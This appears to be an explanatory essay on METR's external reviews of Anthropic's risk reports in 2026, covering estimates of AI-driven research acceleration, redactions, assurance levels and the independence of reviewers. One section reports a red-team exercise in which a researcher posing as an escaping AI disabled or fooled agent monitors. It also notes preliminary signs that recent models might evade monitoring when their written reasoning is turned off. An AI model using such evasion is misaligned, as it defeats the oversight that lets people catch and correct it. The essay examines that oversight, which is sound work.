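METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had evidence that Anthropic hadn't used. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields by itself. People had also been using the model for months by then, with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous branch of science. If METR had relied on Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

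When an argument fails, other evidence can still support its conclusion. Suppose a reviewer starts out 70% confident that a model can't automate research. A survey like Anthropic's might produce a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model can't and 70% of the time if it can, so that result raises the reviewer's confidence only to 75%. Months of uneventful public use might be 95% likely if the model lacks the ability and 10% likely if it has it. Adding that evidence raises the reviewer's confidence from 75% to about 97%.

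The public record wasn't available when Anthropic decided whether to release the model. A company that releases a model on weak evidence and later turns out to be right was partly lucky, since a more dangerous model could have passed the same survey. A model that stays inside the company never gets months of public use. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excluded the newer Mythos Preview.

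METR also found two gaps in the reasoning that a better survey would not fix. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for all other fields, without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also considered only full automation, although research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Six months later, METR and Anthropic disagreed about this kind of speed-up.

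### From a veto to redactions

METR's October review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report was much smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight". They could look for gaps between Anthropic's evidence and its conclusions, but could not independently check whether the internal report described the evidence correctly. They made small changes after comments from Anthropic but didn't alter any conclusions.

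They had agreed to the work before 15 October, when Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier. The November reviews used newer terms. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and no longer mentions a general veto. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

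Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data. The new arrangement made it harder for the company to suppress a bad verdict, though it could still remove the reasons given for that verdict.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Anthropic's public August report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven progress. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

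1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR also had the private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

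The public wording wasn't false, since Anthropic's best guess was below two and it suspected that even this was high, but readers couldn't tell how close to two the estimate was. If the best guess were 1.97 and Anthropic were 95% sure that the true figure lay between about 1.5 and 2.6, there would be roughly a 45% chance that it was already above two. If Anthropic lowered its best guess to 1.85 and remained as uncertain in relative terms, the chance would still be about 28%. Readers can't learn from "not yet" that the chance is that large, and only someone who could compare the two versions would notice the omission.

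METR could accept that the 15 July models posed a low catastrophic risk and still think it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, because an early warning should come before the danger. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic was late to recognise the warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, supplied more evidence on the pace of progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

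| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure in the last row may be lower because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Another possible reason is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

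METR could also ask what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI let people try many experiments they would once have skipped. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and employees can work faster without making faster progress if their extra experiments fail.

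Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone accounts for:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old pace

Cotra judges that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Under the policy as Cotra describes it, the doubling only has to be plausibly due to AI, though a strict reader could object that AI hadn't doubled the pace by itself. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. The baseline is also open to dispute, because a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would exaggerate the later speed-up. METR's estimate describes October, so it doesn't show how fast the company was moving in July.

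Anthropic's position changed within days. In the week of METR's report, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It explained that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### The evidence readers couldn't see

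Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, which METR quotes, was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

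The effect was much greater than in March, when the hidden passages had hardly influenced METR's verdict. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but that alone is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. To narrow the range, they have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding either.

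Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same, and if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing it could increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for this reason and because he considered the material commercially sensitive. But the argument about danger gets stronger as the risk grows, so the public may see the least evidence when it needs it most.

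Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version from Anthropic and read it. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report.

Private disclosure to a public body would address Anthropic's concern about competitors better than publication would. It could also provide a second opinion if the people reading the evidence can assess it. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so a committee without technical staff might learn little from it.

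### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, and METR assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing a company's argument. In the November assessment, by contrast, METR worked from records and interviews and did not request or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

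The most unusual part was a test of the monitors that watch Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company and played the part of an AI model trying to escape detection. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private, and monitors that also covered the notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

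That conclusion holds only while models have to write down their plans where a monitor can read them. In March, METR had mentioned preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models might sometimes competently evade monitoring with their written reasoning turned off. A document review would probably not have exposed this dependence so clearly, because Anthropic could have described the monitors accurately without mentioning how easily a skilled insider could disable them.

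The companies could withdraw from the exercise silently. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but it also means that readers can't tell whether a missing company declined, left after seeing a draft, or was never asked. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is. The reviews of Anthropic were better protected against this because METR could announce them before they were finished.

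### Levels of assurance

Readers can't tell from words such as "review" and "audit" how hard it would have been for a company to mislead the reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four assurance levels to show this. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

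By this standard, METR's reviews rank near the bottom of the scale. The October 2026 review, based on one document, offers the least assurance. The November work offers considerably more, because METR examined internal data for eleven weeks and questioned staff about it. But Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests, and the work ended on a fixed date. METR acknowledged after the 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

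Calling a review an "audit" may overstate it. In the earlier note *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Its work has become much deeper since then, but a customer who reads that "METR reviewed the risk report" should still find out what kind of review it was.

Moving up the scale would require changing who controls the evidence. METR could choose the employees it interviews, for example, or draw its own samples from the company's logs. It could also plant a known problem in the data and see whether the company's process reports it. More reviewers reading the same documents would find more gaps in the argument, but they couldn't detect a false document that was internally consistent.

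### Independence, staffing and authority

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) challenged METR's role before the November findings came out. Critics of such arrangements object that the reviewer depends on the company, has too few people and can't make the company do anything.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR depends more on access, because if Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose the material that makes its reviews valuable. This gives it a reason to avoid conflict even when nobody asks it to.

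The published record offers some evidence against serious bias. METR called the February evidence inadequate and criticised the August wording on acceleration, and Anthropic didn't stop it from publishing either finding. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. If the risk really was low, a good reviewer and a timid one would both have agreed, so readers can't tell from the record which kind METR is until it reviews a company whose risk is high.

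The staffing criticism is harder to answer. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, a little over six person-months. That is more than the four person-months outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's safety case, but little for a question that affects a whole industry. METR also acknowledged in May that it did not have enough expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to closely examine Anthropic's claim that AI research is an early indicator for other fields.

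METR has no authority to delay a release or demand a document. Its influence comes from persuasion and publicity, and Anthropic did change its reports in response. But the timing limits what this influence can achieve. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was by then progressing at twice its former pace, those 16 weeks may have brought roughly as much progress as 32 weeks would have before.

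The case for voluntary access is that, for now, the realistic alternative is usually no access. Without voluntary access, nobody outside Anthropic would have learned that the private estimate was so close to the threshold, or that 15 employees, not 16, had given the reassuring answer. A company that expects punishment for every embarrassing disclosure may also prepare its staff and documents more carefully, so a compulsory inspection could produce less candour.

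This is a good reason to value METR's reviews, but it doesn't justify keeping them voluntary. A company with something serious to hide can decline to take part, and Anthropic is criticized for problems that a more secretive competitor never has to reveal. A law could require every leading developer to admit qualified reviewers and let them show redacted evidence to a regulator. Companies could still keep trade secrets from their rivals, and the regulator could act on a warning without waiting for the company to agree with it.
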